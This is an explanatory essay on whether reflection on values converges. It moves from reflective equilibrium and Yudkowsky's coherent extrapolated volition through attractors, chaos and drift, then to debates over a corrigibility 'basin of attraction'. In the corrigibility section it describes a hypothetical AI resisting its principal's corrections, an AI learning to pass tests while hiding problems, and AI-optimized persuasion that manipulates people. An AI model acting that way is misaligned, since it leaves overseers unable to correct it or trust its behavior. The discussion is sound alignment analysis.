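# Does long reflection on values converge? Stable endpoints, sensitivity to small changes, and drift

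## What it means for reflection on values to converge

In value reflection, a person or group revises its values in response to arguments, cases, facts and experience. This happens in steps, and each change to a judgment or principle carries over to the next argument considered. Reflection converges if it ends at the same values even when it starts differently or takes its steps in a different order. It fails to converge if the endpoints differ or it never settles. Moral philosophers have argued about this for half a century, because many of them explain what is right, or what is good for a person, by what she would accept after thinking it through. Some AI researchers took up the question in the 2000s, proposing that a very capable AI should serve the values people would reach by reflection and not merely the ones they hold today.

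Suppose Marta eats meat, has never thought much about it, and will hear two arguments this year. The argument from pain says that a pig suffers about as much as a dog, and that since she would never treat a dog the way farms treat pigs, she should stop paying for it. The argument from existence says that a pig on a good farm has a decent life, which it would never have had if nobody ate pork. If she hears the argument from pain first, she may give up meat and come to believe that nobody may use an animal as a mere means. The argument from existence then looks to her like an excuse, and she notices that it would also justify breeding people for their organs. If she hears the argument from existence first, she may come to believe that giving a creature a good life does it a favor, even if the life is short. When she later hears the argument from pain, she keeps eating meat but buys it from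 farms that treat their animals better.

Marta hears the same two arguments in both cases but comes away with different principles. She will judge the next question, such as suffering among wild animals or whether it is good to add happy people to the world, by whichever principle she now has. The difference may fade over a hundred steps, as each version of her runs into the considerations she underrated, sees what was wrong with her early principle, and arrives at the same view of meat and much else. It may also persist, or grow until the two versions agree on little about morality.

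Experimental evidence suggests that the order in which people consider cases matters over the first step or two of reflection. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave hypothetical moral scenarios to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied the order. Order affected the judgments of all three groups to a similar degree. It also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

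A pair of trolley cases suggests how the arbitrary order in which people see cases can affect which principles they accept. In the "switch" case, someone diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the "footbridge" case, someone pushes a person into the trolley's path to save the five. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) report that order affected judgments of the switch case more than judgments of the footbridge case, so people who saw the footbridge case first were more likely to judge the two morally equivalent. Someone who judges them equivalent has less reason to accept the doctrine of double effect, which purports to explain why they differ. This resembles Marta's situation on a smaller scale, but it involves only a few cases and the principles closest to them, and such a difference might or might not persist through a hundred more steps of reflection.

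### Reflective equilibrium in two senses

Philosophers usually describe what Marta is doing as the method of reflective equilibrium. John Rawls named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), extending an idea that Nelson Goodman had applied to the rules of logic in 1955. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments in light of relevant argument and theory. Marta starts from considered judgments, the ones she makes when she is well informed, calm and without a stake in the answer. She then looks for principles that would account for them. When a principle and a judgment clash, she gives up one or the other, and she continues until they fit.

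How much a person's views can change depends on the version of reflective equilibrium they use. In the narrow version, they only resolve inconsistencies among the views they started with. In the wide version, they also weigh rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories about persons, psychology or economics. Any starting conviction can be revised. Rawls called even the firmest ones "provisional fixed points", and he allowed that a person's sense of justice might undergo a radical shift.

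Rawls remarks in his original definition of reflective equilibrium, reproduced in Mikhail (2011), *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, that the equilibrium "is not necessarily stable". A new case can upset it, as can re-examining the assumptions behind the principles. In an example from an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, many people at first think that rationing medical care by age is as unacceptable as rationing it by race. Some change their minds when they notice that everyone ages and nobody changes race, so a rule about age, applied over whole lives, need not treat one person worse than another. Their beliefs may have fitted together before the change and may do so again afterward.

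Writers on AI often use the same phrase for something far more demanding, the coherent state a person would be in after considering every moral argument there is. In dynamical systems terms, this is a fixed point, a state that the next step of reflection leaves unchanged. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes something close to this, an "optimal equilibrium" of judgments, principles and theories that a person no longer feels inclined to revise. That condition is still weaker, since she may feel this way only because she has not yet heard the argument that would change her views.

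The two senses are easy to confuse. Marta could be in equilibrium in Rawls's sense every evening of her life and never come any closer to a final equilibrium. Evidence that people can make their beliefs coherent is therefore weak evidence that those beliefs are converging. No one could check for convergence directly either, because Rawls doubted that a person could ever work through all the principles and arguments that a wide equilibrium requires.

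### One endpoint, several or none

The method doesn't guarantee that an eventual equilibrium exists, or that there is only one. Marta might end up with the same values whatever order she meets the arguments in. She might have several possible endpoints, with the order determining which she reaches. Or she might have no endpoint, and move among a handful of outlooks over the years as she revisits old arguments, finds one more persuasive than she remembered, and changes her mind again. Speaking of "her reflective equilibrium" in the eventual sense assumes that the first possibility is true.

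According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls accepted that even one person may have no unique reflective equilibrium, and that her starting judgments or the "course of reflection itself" may affect where she ends up. He set the matter aside, but his critics pursued it and raised different problems. David Copp objected in 1985 that a person can change her mind while the facts stay the same, which makes equilibrium a drifting standard. D. W. Haslett worried in 1987 that one person's principles and judgments might fit together in several combinations at once. Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni later called the method fragile, because some features of a person's beliefs can trigger large changes in the equilibrium she reaches.

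Defenders reply that the method can justify beliefs without leading everyone, or anyone, to a unique result. A belief may become better justified by surviving scrutiny and fitting with the rest of what a person thinks, even if she later gives it up. This seems right about justification, but it doesn't show that her beliefs will stop drifting.

A more relevant reply is that wide equilibrium also includes psychology. If Marta learns about order effects, she can go through the two arguments again in reverse and see whether her verdict holds. Reflection would then include a way to correct for its own accidents, such as the order in which she considered the arguments. How well this works is an empirical question, and the early evidence is mixed at best. In the study of philosophers that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, neither reflection nor expertise reduced order and framing effects.

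Philosophers distinguish intrapersonal convergence, in which one person reaches the same endpoint on every run, from interpersonal convergence, in which different people reach the same endpoint. If Marta reaches different endpoints on different runs, nothing guarantees that she will agree with her neighbor. Intrapersonal convergence does not guarantee interpersonal convergence either, because each person could have exactly one endpoint that differs from everyone else's.

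In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath described an extreme case, a person whose considered judgment is that morality requires killing at random. The standard account of reflective equilibrium doesn't exclude that judgment at the start, and defenders of the method concede that she might still hold it in equilibrium. Her reflection could therefore be stable without bringing her to the view most people hold.

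For less extreme disagreements, T. M. Scanlon advises tracing two conflicting equilibria back to the points where they diverged. The parties may have started from different judgments, adjusted them differently later, or considered different principles, and at each point one can ask who chose better. Asking this is itself further reflection, and it may bring their views together. If both sets of choices still look good, Scanlon accepts that two conflicting views can be equally justified.

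### Idealized values and what depends on them

Idealized values are those someone would hold after reflecting under better conditions than real life offers. LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition*, a page on an online forum about reasoning and AI, lists the usual improvements: more knowledge, time to consider more arguments, and greater self-understanding and self-control. A man bent on revenge against another family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations, and on this view he never "really" wanted revenge. The page traces the approach to Rawls and Goodman and to the ideal advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton. In these theories, roughly, what is good for a person depends on what a better-informed version of her would want for her.

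Some changes of mind don't count as improvements. The same LessWrong page gives the hypothetical example of a rotating pattern of pixels that alters a viewer's values by interfering with the brain, and it excludes such influences. In ordinary cases it is harder to tell a good argument from something that merely causes belief, and Marta would have to do so using the standards she has at the time. If her two versions acquire different standards of argument, the idealization will magnify their disagreement.

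If the endpoints of Marta's reflection differ, "what Marta would want on reflection" has no single answer. She would want one thing if she heard about pain first and another if she heard about existence first, so telling her to follow her idealized values doesn't yet tell her what to do. She could declare one order of arguments correct, average the endpoints in some way, or act only where they agree, but each of these is a further choice about values, of the kind she hoped reflection would settle. An AI built to act on her idealized values would have the same problem, and some incidental decision by its designers might settle it. If the endpoints coincide, early accidents matter much less, and continuing to reflect is more important than starting well.

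### Yudkowsky's proposal

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2004) proposed building a superintelligence around idealized values and planned for the possibility that those values would not converge. He started with a simple example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. Extrapolated volition extends this to what a person would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wished to be.

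The extension soon gets hard. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer and someone asks what his volition implies for an AI's code. He would need years of education before he could answer. Yudkowsky adds that versions of Fred in different quantum branches, histories that split through physical chance, would probably write different AIs. So he did not assume intrapersonal convergence, even in his own example.

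He offers three measures of how an extrapolation can go wrong, and calls them ad hoc:

- Spread is the degree to which the extrapolated volition becomes unpredictable, intractable or random. If the best available forecast is a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, his volition about bananas is spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. A person who would not want the banana if he got it, and would complain if he did not, is muddled.
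- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At short distance he would readily agree. At medium distance he would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious, and at long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

Marta's problem is mainly one of spread, because her reflection could reach either of two endpoints and she can't tell which. Distance from her current values is a separate matter. Every route her reflection might take could lead to the same place, but she might find little comfort in that if the place is unintelligible to her today. More idealization can reduce spread, but it doesn't always. A man unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. But if he is unsure what kind of person to become, that one uncertainty can make a very large number of his later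 decisions uncertain too.

Yudkowsky proposes that the AI should carry out humankind's extrapolated volition "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" and where people's wishes cohere. These two conditions correspond loosely to the distinction between one reasoner and many. The extrapolation diverges when humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made, and in those cases Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the options open and wait. Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, without strong opposition.

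He also thinks the AI should need less certainty to prevent something than to promote something. For example, an 80% chance that our incomprehensible far-future selves will value cheesecake enormously may not be a reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

When spread and muddle together grow too large, the AI should leave the question pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or go through a controlled shutdown, rather than guess. If human volition as a whole is too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt must "fail visibly and safely". Chaos here means the sum of spread and muddle, which is looser than the mathematical notion, in which tiny differences grow exponentially.

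Yudkowsky had some hope that this could be avoided. Many disagreements rest on mistakes of fact, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have, and extrapolation should reduce all of these. A population may also be more predictable than its members. In his example, an AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated humanity would agree with some proposition, even if it had little idea whether any given person would. Such a verdict requires only that the distribution of outcomes across billions of people be stable, even if Marta has no single endpoint. This is a much weaker condition than convergence, and it might be enough for a few urgent measures.

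He thought it quite unlikely that everyone would arrive at a single grand moral theory, and he accepted "humanity wants nothing coherent" as a possible answer. He was also unsure whether different reasonable starting definitions of volition would all lead to the same final definition or fall into different self-consistent attractors (states that nearby starting points move towards and then stay in). He was willing to accept several attractors, as long as the result was a good place to live.

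A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, distinguishes partial from total failures to converge. After extrapolation, people might agree that they don't want to be killed by an AI that turns everything into paperclips, but never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent the deaths and not intervene over the toppings. If the extrapolation finds no agreement even about the paperclips, the designers have probably chosen a poor definition of volition and should reconsider it.

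That last piece of advice is risky because designers who treat every incoherent result as a sign of a bad definition, and keep trying new ones, will eventually get a coherent answer whether or not people's values converge. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed letting the system vary only how far it extrapolates and which of two orders of evaluation it uses. If those changes don't produce a coherent result, the system must fail. The Arbital page likewise warns against making a dozen attempts, because the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

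## Attractors, basins, chaos and drift in exact terms

The mathematics of change over time has exact terms for the ways Marta's values could change, and a few lines of arithmetic show how they differ. We can treat her values after n steps of reflection as a state, xₙ, and one step of reflection as an update rule, f, that turns each state into the next: xₙ₊₁ = f(xₙ). A realistic state would need many numbers, such as one for the weight she gives to animal pain and another for honesty, but a single number is enough to produce all the patterns that matter here.

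A fixed point is a state x with f(x) = x. It can be stable, like a marble at the bottom of a bowl, or unstable, like a pencil balanced on its tip.

An attractor is more general. Aguirre, Viana and Sanjuán (2009), in *Fractal structures in nonlinear dynamics*, define it as a closed and bounded set of states that meets four conditions. A chain that starts in the set stays in it. Chains that start close enough get ever closer to it. No smaller part of the set meets these first two conditions. Finally, a chain nudged slightly off the set never strays far from it. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting points that lead to it, and a basin boundary separates one basin from the next. Principia Cybernetica, an online encyclopedia of systems theory, compares attractors to lakes. Raindrops that land a meter apart, on opposite sides of a ridge, may end up in different lakes.

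An attractor can be a state of rest or a pattern of continuing motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) lists four types: a single point, a loop that repeats, a regular pattern without a fixed period, and the chaotic type, an intricate pattern that never seems to repeat.

### One endpoint from every start

The logistic map is the rule x → rx(1 − x), where x lies between 0 and 1 and r is a constant. With r = 2.5, a start of 0.1 leads to 0.225, 0.436, 0.615, 0.592, 0.604 and 0.598, closing in on 0.6. That is a fixed point, since 2.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. Every start strictly between 0 and 1 converges to 0.6. Zero is also a fixed point, but it is unstable, so a chain that starts slightly above it moves away.

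Each step multiplies a small difference by roughly the slope of the rule, f′(x) = r(1 − 2x), which equals −0.5 at the fixed point. Two chains near 0.6 that differ by 0.01 will differ by about 0.005 after one step and 0.0025 after two. Because the slope is negative, the higher chain becomes the lower one at each step.

Far from 0.6, the same rule can move chains apart. If two chains start at 0.01 and 0.02, the gap between them grows to 0.024, 0.056, 0.116 and 0.174 over the first four steps, then shrinks to less than 0.01 by the eighth. So even if the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers grew over the first few steps of reflection, everyone could still reach the same endpoint.

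The Lyapunov exponent summarizes how differences behave over a whole chain. Knill (2005), in *Lyapunov Exponent*, gives the formula for a rule with one variable:

λ = lim (n → ∞) of (1/n) × [log|f′(x₀)| + log|f′(x₁)| + … + log|f′(xₙ₋₁)|]

Each term is the logarithm of the factor by which one step multiplies a very small difference, so λ is the average rate per step. If λ is positive, small differences grow exponentially on average, and if it is negative, they shrink. Individual steps can differ widely from the average. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an uncertainty grows by factors of 4, 3, 1/3, 4 and 2 over five steps. It ends up 32 times larger, an average doubling per step, although it shrank on the third. For the logistic map at r = 2.5, λ is log 0.5, or about −0.69.

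If r rises to 3.3, the chain ends up alternating between about 0.479 and 0.824 instead of settling on one number. The exponent is still negative, because the loop attracts nearby chains. But two chains can enter the loop out of step, with one at the low value whenever the other is at the high one, and then they stay 0.34 apart forever. Two versions of Marta could likewise disagree every evening while alternating between the same two views.

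### Chaos within bounds

With r = 4, the same rule never settles for almost any start. The chains from 0.2 and 0.2001 look identical at first and have nothing to do with each other by the thirteenth step:

| Step | Start 0.2 | Start 0.2001 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2001 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.5854 | 0.5815 | 0.0039 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.371 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.148 | 0.249 | 0.101 |
| 11 | 0.504 | 0.748 | 0.244 |
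| 13 | 0.000 | 0.743 | 0.743 |

Knill proves that the exponent here is log 2 for all but a countable set of starting points, so a small difference doubles at each step on average. Thirteen doublings would turn 0.0001 into about 0.8, close to what the table shows. Two chains that start one part in ten million billion apart separate visibly after about 50 steps, and starting them a thousand times closer delays the separation by only ten steps.

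The distance can't keep doubling, because both chains stay between 0 and 1. The rule stretches that interval to twice its length, which separates nearby points, then folds it back onto itself, which keeps them within the interval. After about a dozen steps, the distance fluctuates irregularly around an average of about 0.4.

The long-run frequencies are still stable. From almost every starting point, a chain spends about 20% of its steps below 0.1, another 20% above 0.9, and only about 6% between 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who knew the rule could predict quite precisely how often Marta would hold each range of views, though not where she would be at step 1,000.

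### Two endpoints and a border

The equation dx/dt = x − x³ describes continuous change, and it becomes an update rule if each step is one unit of time. It has fixed points at −1, 0 and +1. Starting from +0.01, x moves to 0.027, 0.074, 0.197, 0.479, 0.829 and 0.971 over six steps and approaches +1. Starting from −0.01, it takes the same values with the signs reversed and approaches −1. The positive numbers are the basin of +1, the negative numbers are the basin of −1, and the unstable fixed point at 0 is the boundary between them.

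Two starts only 0.02 apart therefore end up 2 apart, while starts of 0.01 and 0.5, which are much farther apart, end up together. Differences grow in proportion to eᵗ near 0 and shrink in proportion to e⁻²ᵗ near either endpoint. Since each chain spends nearly all its time near an endpoint, its Lyapunov exponent is −2. A negative exponent shows that the effects of small disturbances shrink where the chain now is. It doesn't show whether there is another endpoint across a border, which is what someone asking about Marta's idealized values would most like to know.

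The boundary in this example is a single point, but in other systems it is much more complicated. McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) distinguished smooth basin boundaries from fractal ones, which have fine structure at every scale, and concluded that fractal boundaries should be common in typical dynamical systems. For example, a pendulum with an iron bob swinging over three magnets always comes to rest near one of them, but a tiny change in where it is released can change which one.

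This unpredictability about the final outcome, which Aguirre and colleagues call final state sensitivity, differs from the chaos at r = 4 because every chain settles. Measuring the start more precisely also does little to reduce it. With a smooth boundary, a tenfold gain in precision cuts the share of starts with an uncertain endpoint to a tenth. With a fractal boundary, that share falls in proportion to the error raised to a power below 1. If the power is 0.1, halving the share requires a thousandfold gain in precision.

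Systems with several basins are not unusual. *The Basins Zoo* (Wagemakers, 2025) catalogs systems with more than one attractor from across the sciences and supplies code to draw their basins. It shows that simple rules often have several endpoints, but not whether moral reflection follows such a rule.

### Drift

In a random walk, x moves up or down by 1 at each step with equal chance, so the next state depends on a coin toss as well as on the current state. After n steps, the change in x is a sum of n independent terms, each +1 or −1. Squaring the sum gives n terms equal to 1, plus cross terms that average to zero. The average squared distance from the start is therefore n, and the typical distance is √n, which is about 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000.

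A random walk has no force pulling it back and no limit on how far it can go. If two walkers flip separate coins, the typical gap between them after n steps grows as √(2n), even if they start at the same place. If they share one coin, the gap never changes. Small differences in starting values therefore matter very little, while differences in the steps taken along the way accumulate permanently.

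Drift can also be deterministic. Under the rule x → 1.1x, a chain that starts at 0.5 exceeds 58 after fifty steps, and the difference between any two chains grows by 10% at each step. A reasoner who became a little more extreme at every step would look like this. The Lyapunov exponent is positive, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count this as chaos, because chaos also requires something that brings the values back, and here they grow without limit and never return to where they started.

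### How fast differences grow and how many endpoints exist

A system can be chaotic and still have an attractor, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. In the logistic map at r = 4, with the numbers from 0 to 1 as the possible states, the chaotic pattern fills the whole interval and is itself the attractor. Almost every start leads to the same long-run behavior, even though differences grow fast. By comparison, x − x³ has two attractors, and differences shrink in the long run.

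A rule can also combine growing differences with several endpoints. For example, positive numbers could follow the r = 4 rule and negative numbers its mirror image. A chain would then jump about unpredictably but keep the sign it started with, staying either between 0 and 1 or between −1 and 0. If the sign stands for whether Marta cares about animals at all, and the size for how much, then her starting point determines whether she will care a hundred steps from now, but nobody can forecast how much.

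Whether her reflection "converges" in this example depends on how finely one distinguishes endpoints. The sign of each chain is stable, but its exact value never settles. A coarser description can also merge endpoints. If a decision depends only on x², then +1 and −1 lead to the same choice, and the border between their basins has no practical importance. Arbital's example of people who agree about paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings has this structure. *Arbitrariness in Defining Fractal Basins* (Motter and Letelier, 2001) discusses a version of this problem in physics, where the measured complexity of a basin boundary depends on how one defines the basins.

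So a claim that reflection converges should state its resolution, such as "the same ranking of these ten policies" or "the same moral theory". Otherwise, two people can look at identical chains and disagree about whether they converge. Changing the units of measurement matters less. Knill shows that the Lyapunov exponent stays the same under a smooth, reversible relabeling of the states. A coarse label, such as the sign of the state, is not reversible, so it can hide the chaos altogether.

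Each picture leaves its own signature in the distance between two chains that start close together:

| Picture | Distance at first | Distance after many steps | Effect of a smaller initial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One basin with a fixed point | May widen for a while, then shrinks by a roughly constant factor | Goes to zero | The gap vanishes sooner |
| Several basins, each with a fixed point | As above for two starts in one basin; grows if a boundary lies between them | Zero for most pairs, large and constant for pairs that a boundary separates | Fewer pairs split, but those that do end up just as far apart |
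| Chaos within bounds | Grows exponentially on average, with occasional reversals | Fluctuates around a level set by the size of the attractor | The same level, a few steps later |
| Drift, as a random walk with separate coins | Grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps | Keeps growing without a ceiling | Almost none |

Early steps alone can't distinguish these cases. In the one-basin example, the gap between starts of 0.01 and 0.02 grew 17-fold over four steps, slightly more than the 16-fold growth that four average doublings would give at r = 4. Someone who saw only those steps would probably diagnose chaos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any growth in uncertainty in real data can be fitted with an exponential. Lyapunov exponents strictly apply to infinitely small differences over unlimited time, and no record of a person's reflection provides either. To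 tell the cases apart in practice, an experimenter needs many pairs of chains, run long enough to see whether the gap closes, levels off or keeps growing.

### Chaos in the brain

Some evidence suggests that chaos, in the literal sense, is relevant to human thought. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of the research group AI Impacts reviewed the neuroscience in *Chaos in Humans* (2023) and found both chaotic and orderly behavior at almost every scale, from single neurons up. In one network of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty about the network's state doubles every 5 to 10 milliseconds. During an epileptic seizure, recordings of the whole brain are clearly chaotic, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. For normal brain activity the evidence is disputed, because some kinds of noise produce similar recordings.

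From this, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original's behavior within about a second. If so, no one could compute the sequence of thoughts Marta will have this afternoon, however intelligent they were and however good their scan of her brain.

The one-second figure is rough because prediction takes longer than one doubling time to fail. An error of one part in a million must double about twenty times to become large. That takes a fifth of a second or less at the guinea pig rate, but 6 to 10 seconds at the seizure rate. The conclusion still holds, since ten seconds is a tiny part of a life spent reflecting.

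A chaotic system's statistics may be predictable even when its detailed behavior is not. Weather forecasts become useless after about ten days, but historical averages still give a fair idea of next July's weather. Heninger and Johnson (2023) note in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that the statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems are predictable, and that one can draw realistic samples from them. They add two exceptions: the statistics may change unpredictably over time, or the system may have several chaotic patterns, and its starting state determines which one it falls into. The second exception is again the problem of several basins. Heninger and Johnson leave open how far either exception applies to the brain as a whole.

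They also argue that some things about people are predictable. Some behavior depends on parts of the brain that are not behaving chaotically, and some depends on statistics that remain stable. People can also predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works because their brains have similar structures.

Chaotic neurons need not produce chaotic values. If values depend on averages over many neurons, or on stable patterns of connection, the small-scale chaos can cancel out, much as the random motion of a table's molecules doesn't move the table. As a modest example, AI Impacts reports that the smell-processing region of a rabbit's brain is normally chaotic, but a smell the rabbit has learned switches it to a regular rhythm specific to that smell. Most people also keep their moral convictions for years. Small differences in brain activity can double in half a second,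 which allows more than 170,000 doublings a day, so if values were equally sensitive, people would wake up each morning with unrelated convictions.

Neural chaos could still affect reflection indirectly, by producing the small differences. It may determine whether Marta thinks of her dog while reading about pigs, and so which argument she takes seriously first. That difference fades if the rule her reflection follows has only one basin, but it might determine where she ends up if she is near a boundary between basins.

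### What the model leaves out

The rule xₙ₊₁ = f(xₙ) treats Marta as a closed system, but new arguments, facts and experiences keep arriving. Adding an input uₙ for the argument she hears at step n gives xₙ₊₁ = f(xₙ, uₙ). With inputs, people's views can converge on each other even if they never reach a stable endpoint. For example, under the rule xₙ₊₁ = 0.5xₙ + uₙ, two people who hear the same arguments in the same order halve their disagreement at every step, whatever the arguments are, but neither settles as long as the arguments keep varying.

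The order of arguments can matter in this version too. Starting from 0, an argument worth 1 followed by one worth 0 leaves x at 0.5, while the reverse order leaves it at 1. Ten more steps with the same arguments shrink that difference by a factor of about a thousand. Under the plain sum x → x + u, order makes no difference, but each argument has a permanent effect, so two people who hear different arguments may never return to the same x.

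More fundamentally, the model omits that reflection can change the rule f itself. Marta may come to distrust her intuitions about strange cases, or decide that simple theories deserve more weight, and then respond differently to the same argument. In theory, the model can account for this by including the rule in the state. But the enlarged state may have no natural limits, and values that were a fixed point may stop being one when the rule changes.

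Leaving things out is also riskier in these nonlinear models than in linear ones, where a small omission causes a proportionally small error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear that any factor is negligible in a nonlinear model, and making the model slightly more realistic can make its predictions worse. The four examples therefore can't predict how anyone's values will develop, but they can show which observations would count for or against each picture.

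## Claims of a basin of attraction in AI alignment writing

Some AI researchers hope that a basin of attraction will make it easier to give an AI the right values. If an AI that starts with roughly the right values tends to move closer to them, its designers don't need to get everything correct on the first try. These writers rarely specify an update rule, so their "basin" is an analogy. They apply it to at least three things: an AI's willingness to accept correction, its learning of what people value, and people's own reflection.

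### Christiano's argument about deference

The best-known claim of a basin of attraction concerns corrigibility. An AI is corrigible if it helps the people in charge of it find and fix its mistakes. It keeps them informed, doesn't deceive them, and lets them change it or switch it off. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Jeremy Gillen, 2025) traces the idea of a basin to a 2017 proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

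Christiano first considers an AI whose values are a slightly distorted copy of its overseer's. It wants any successor it designs to share its own values, so it passes the distortion on, perhaps with new errors. A corrigible AI instead wants its successor to share the overseer's values. It knows those values only roughly, but even a rough understanding includes the overseer's wish for the AI to understand them better. So it accepts corrections and builds successors that understand the overseer more accurately. Errors shrink from one version to the next, and the designers only have to start "close enough".

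Suppose an AI buys Marta's food and wrongly believes that she cares only about price. If it wants low prices for their own sake, it has a reason to stop her from changing its settings, because afterwards it would spend more. If it wants whatever Marta wants, it will let her change them, and may ask her about farms before it orders. This second AI can recover from most errors, such as being wrong about her diet or budget, as long as it is right about the few things that correction depends on. If it wrongly believes that her complaints are passing moods that she would want it to ignore, it will not recover, because it will ignore the complaints that could correct it.

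In *0. CAST* (2024), Max Harms proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal. He argues that almost any other goal gives an AI a reason to protect that goal from change. An almost-corrigible AI, by contrast, should help people make it more corrigible. Unlike Christiano, he doesn't expect corrigibility to emerge automatically from training an AI to satisfy people's local preferences.

Gillen objects that this process can fix only the errors that someone notices. He compares AI developers to engineers building an ocean-going cargo ship who can test it only on a lake. They will soon fix the leaks and the drag, but they can't learn there what a storm will do to the hull after ten years at sea. Developers likewise test an AI before it has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Training away each bad behavior they see may only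 teach the AI to pass their tests, and would then also remove the evidence of the problem. Gillen considers this path to corrigibility nearly certain to fail.

He reports some success in persuading Harms and another researcher, Seth Herd, who commented that "there really isn't much of a basin". According to *Any corrigibility naysayers outside of MIRI?*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think that corrigibility is so contrary to the nature of capable agents that no such basin exists in practice.

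Peter McCluskey (2026), in *Corrigibility Scales To Value Alignment*, is more hopeful. He expects a corrigible AI to keep learning what its principal (the person it serves) wants, until it is practically indistinguishable from an AI that shares the principal's values. He replies that Gillen's objection shows that alignment is hard in general and gives no reason to prefer another approach. That is a fair point about which approach to choose, but it doesn't show that the basin exists. McCluskey also grants that a principal's instructions may differ from the principal's values, and that a principal might get into the habit of approving whatever the AI proposes.

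### When the overseer is wrong

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai asks what happens if the overseer's own values are mistaken. He treats the overseer and the corrigible AI as a single agent, which may have a distorted version of the overseer's true values even if the AI understands the overseer perfectly. To conclude that this agent is safe, one has to assume a second basin, around those true values, that draws it in. But if that basin exists, designers can also rely on it when using other methods, such as ambitious value learning, in which an AI learns a full account of human values and acts on it. Christiano's reason for preferring corrigibility would then be much weaker.

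Dai gives three kinds of distortion, and they do different things to a chain of reflection:

- Object-level distortions are mistaken values, such as giving too much weight to a contemporary religion or ideology. They put the chain at a bad starting point, which is the kind of error a basin can correct.
- Meta-level distortions affect how someone's values will change. Examples are a lack of interest in opposing arguments, giving social status to people who are morally certain, and powerful people's taste for advisers who agree with them. These are faults in the update rule itself, so they can disable the process that would have corrected them.
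- Incautious choices arise in new and dangerous situations, where someone may try an exotic experience, modify her own mind, or read messages that an AI has optimized for persuasion. A single step of this kind could carry her out of a basin that would have absorbed a hundred ordinary mistakes.

One commenter defends Christiano by arguing that mistaken values are a catastrophe only if they get locked in, which corrigibility is meant to prevent, whereas an AI that acts on its best guess about human values might make that guess permanent. Dai answers that a corrigible AI could equally lock in its overseer's bad habits. With a value learner, people could at least inspect what it had learned about those habits and might be alarmed by it. The commenter's argument still counts against Dai's claim that the second basin would help every approach, because a basin helps only if the process keeps running.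 It would not help a value learner that stopped updating on its first day.

Another commenter argues that the overseer's deep values are already a fact about her that a sufficiently capable AI could discover. Every successor in the chain would look back at the same overseer, so it would be strange if they all made the same mistake about her. This is a good argument about copying errors, but it assumes that she has a single set of deep values to discover, which may not be true.

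Dai notes that his question makes sense only if people can be wrong about their own values. A further comment is that the only way to find someone's "true values" may be to see where the kind of reflection she most endorses reliably ends up. On that view, asking whether there is a basin around Marta's true values is the same as asking whether she has true values.

In *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), Dai still lists corrigibility among the alignment ideas with unsolved problems. He also says that power and AI manipulation could corrupt human values.

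### How wide, and how many endpoints

In the first reply to Dai's post, the researcher Abram Demski guessed that there is a broad basin around human values if people are "appropriately careful", which means that the basin is very thin in some dimensions and very thick in others. Marta's AI had a basin of this shape, since it could recover from errors about her diet but not from an error about her complaints. Demski's hope rests on careful methods of reasoning that find their own faults. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough, since he estimated, generously, that three people were working full time on the relevant questions. Without more effort, he thought, a good outcome would depend on the basin happening to be thick in every dimension.

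"Broad" can also mean that human values are a forgiving target, so that an AI could optimize for any nearby set of values and still produce a future people would be happy with. Or it can mean that they are a natural target, one that most learning systems would find because it is simple to represent. Neither meaning implies that an AI with slightly different values would move closer to human values over time, as it would in a basin of attraction. Evidence that small errors are harmless therefore doesn't show that they shrink, as convergence would require.

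A commenter on Dai's post suggests that reflection may favor simple values, much as neural network training favors simple functions. Networks learn good cat classifiers because of this bias, even though countless more complicated functions would fit the same data. Reflection may work similarly, since removing a contradiction from one's values makes them simpler. This could explain why reflection removes clutter, but it wouldn't bring Marta's two versions together, because "never use an animal as a mere means" and "giving a creature a good life does it a favor" are about equally simple.

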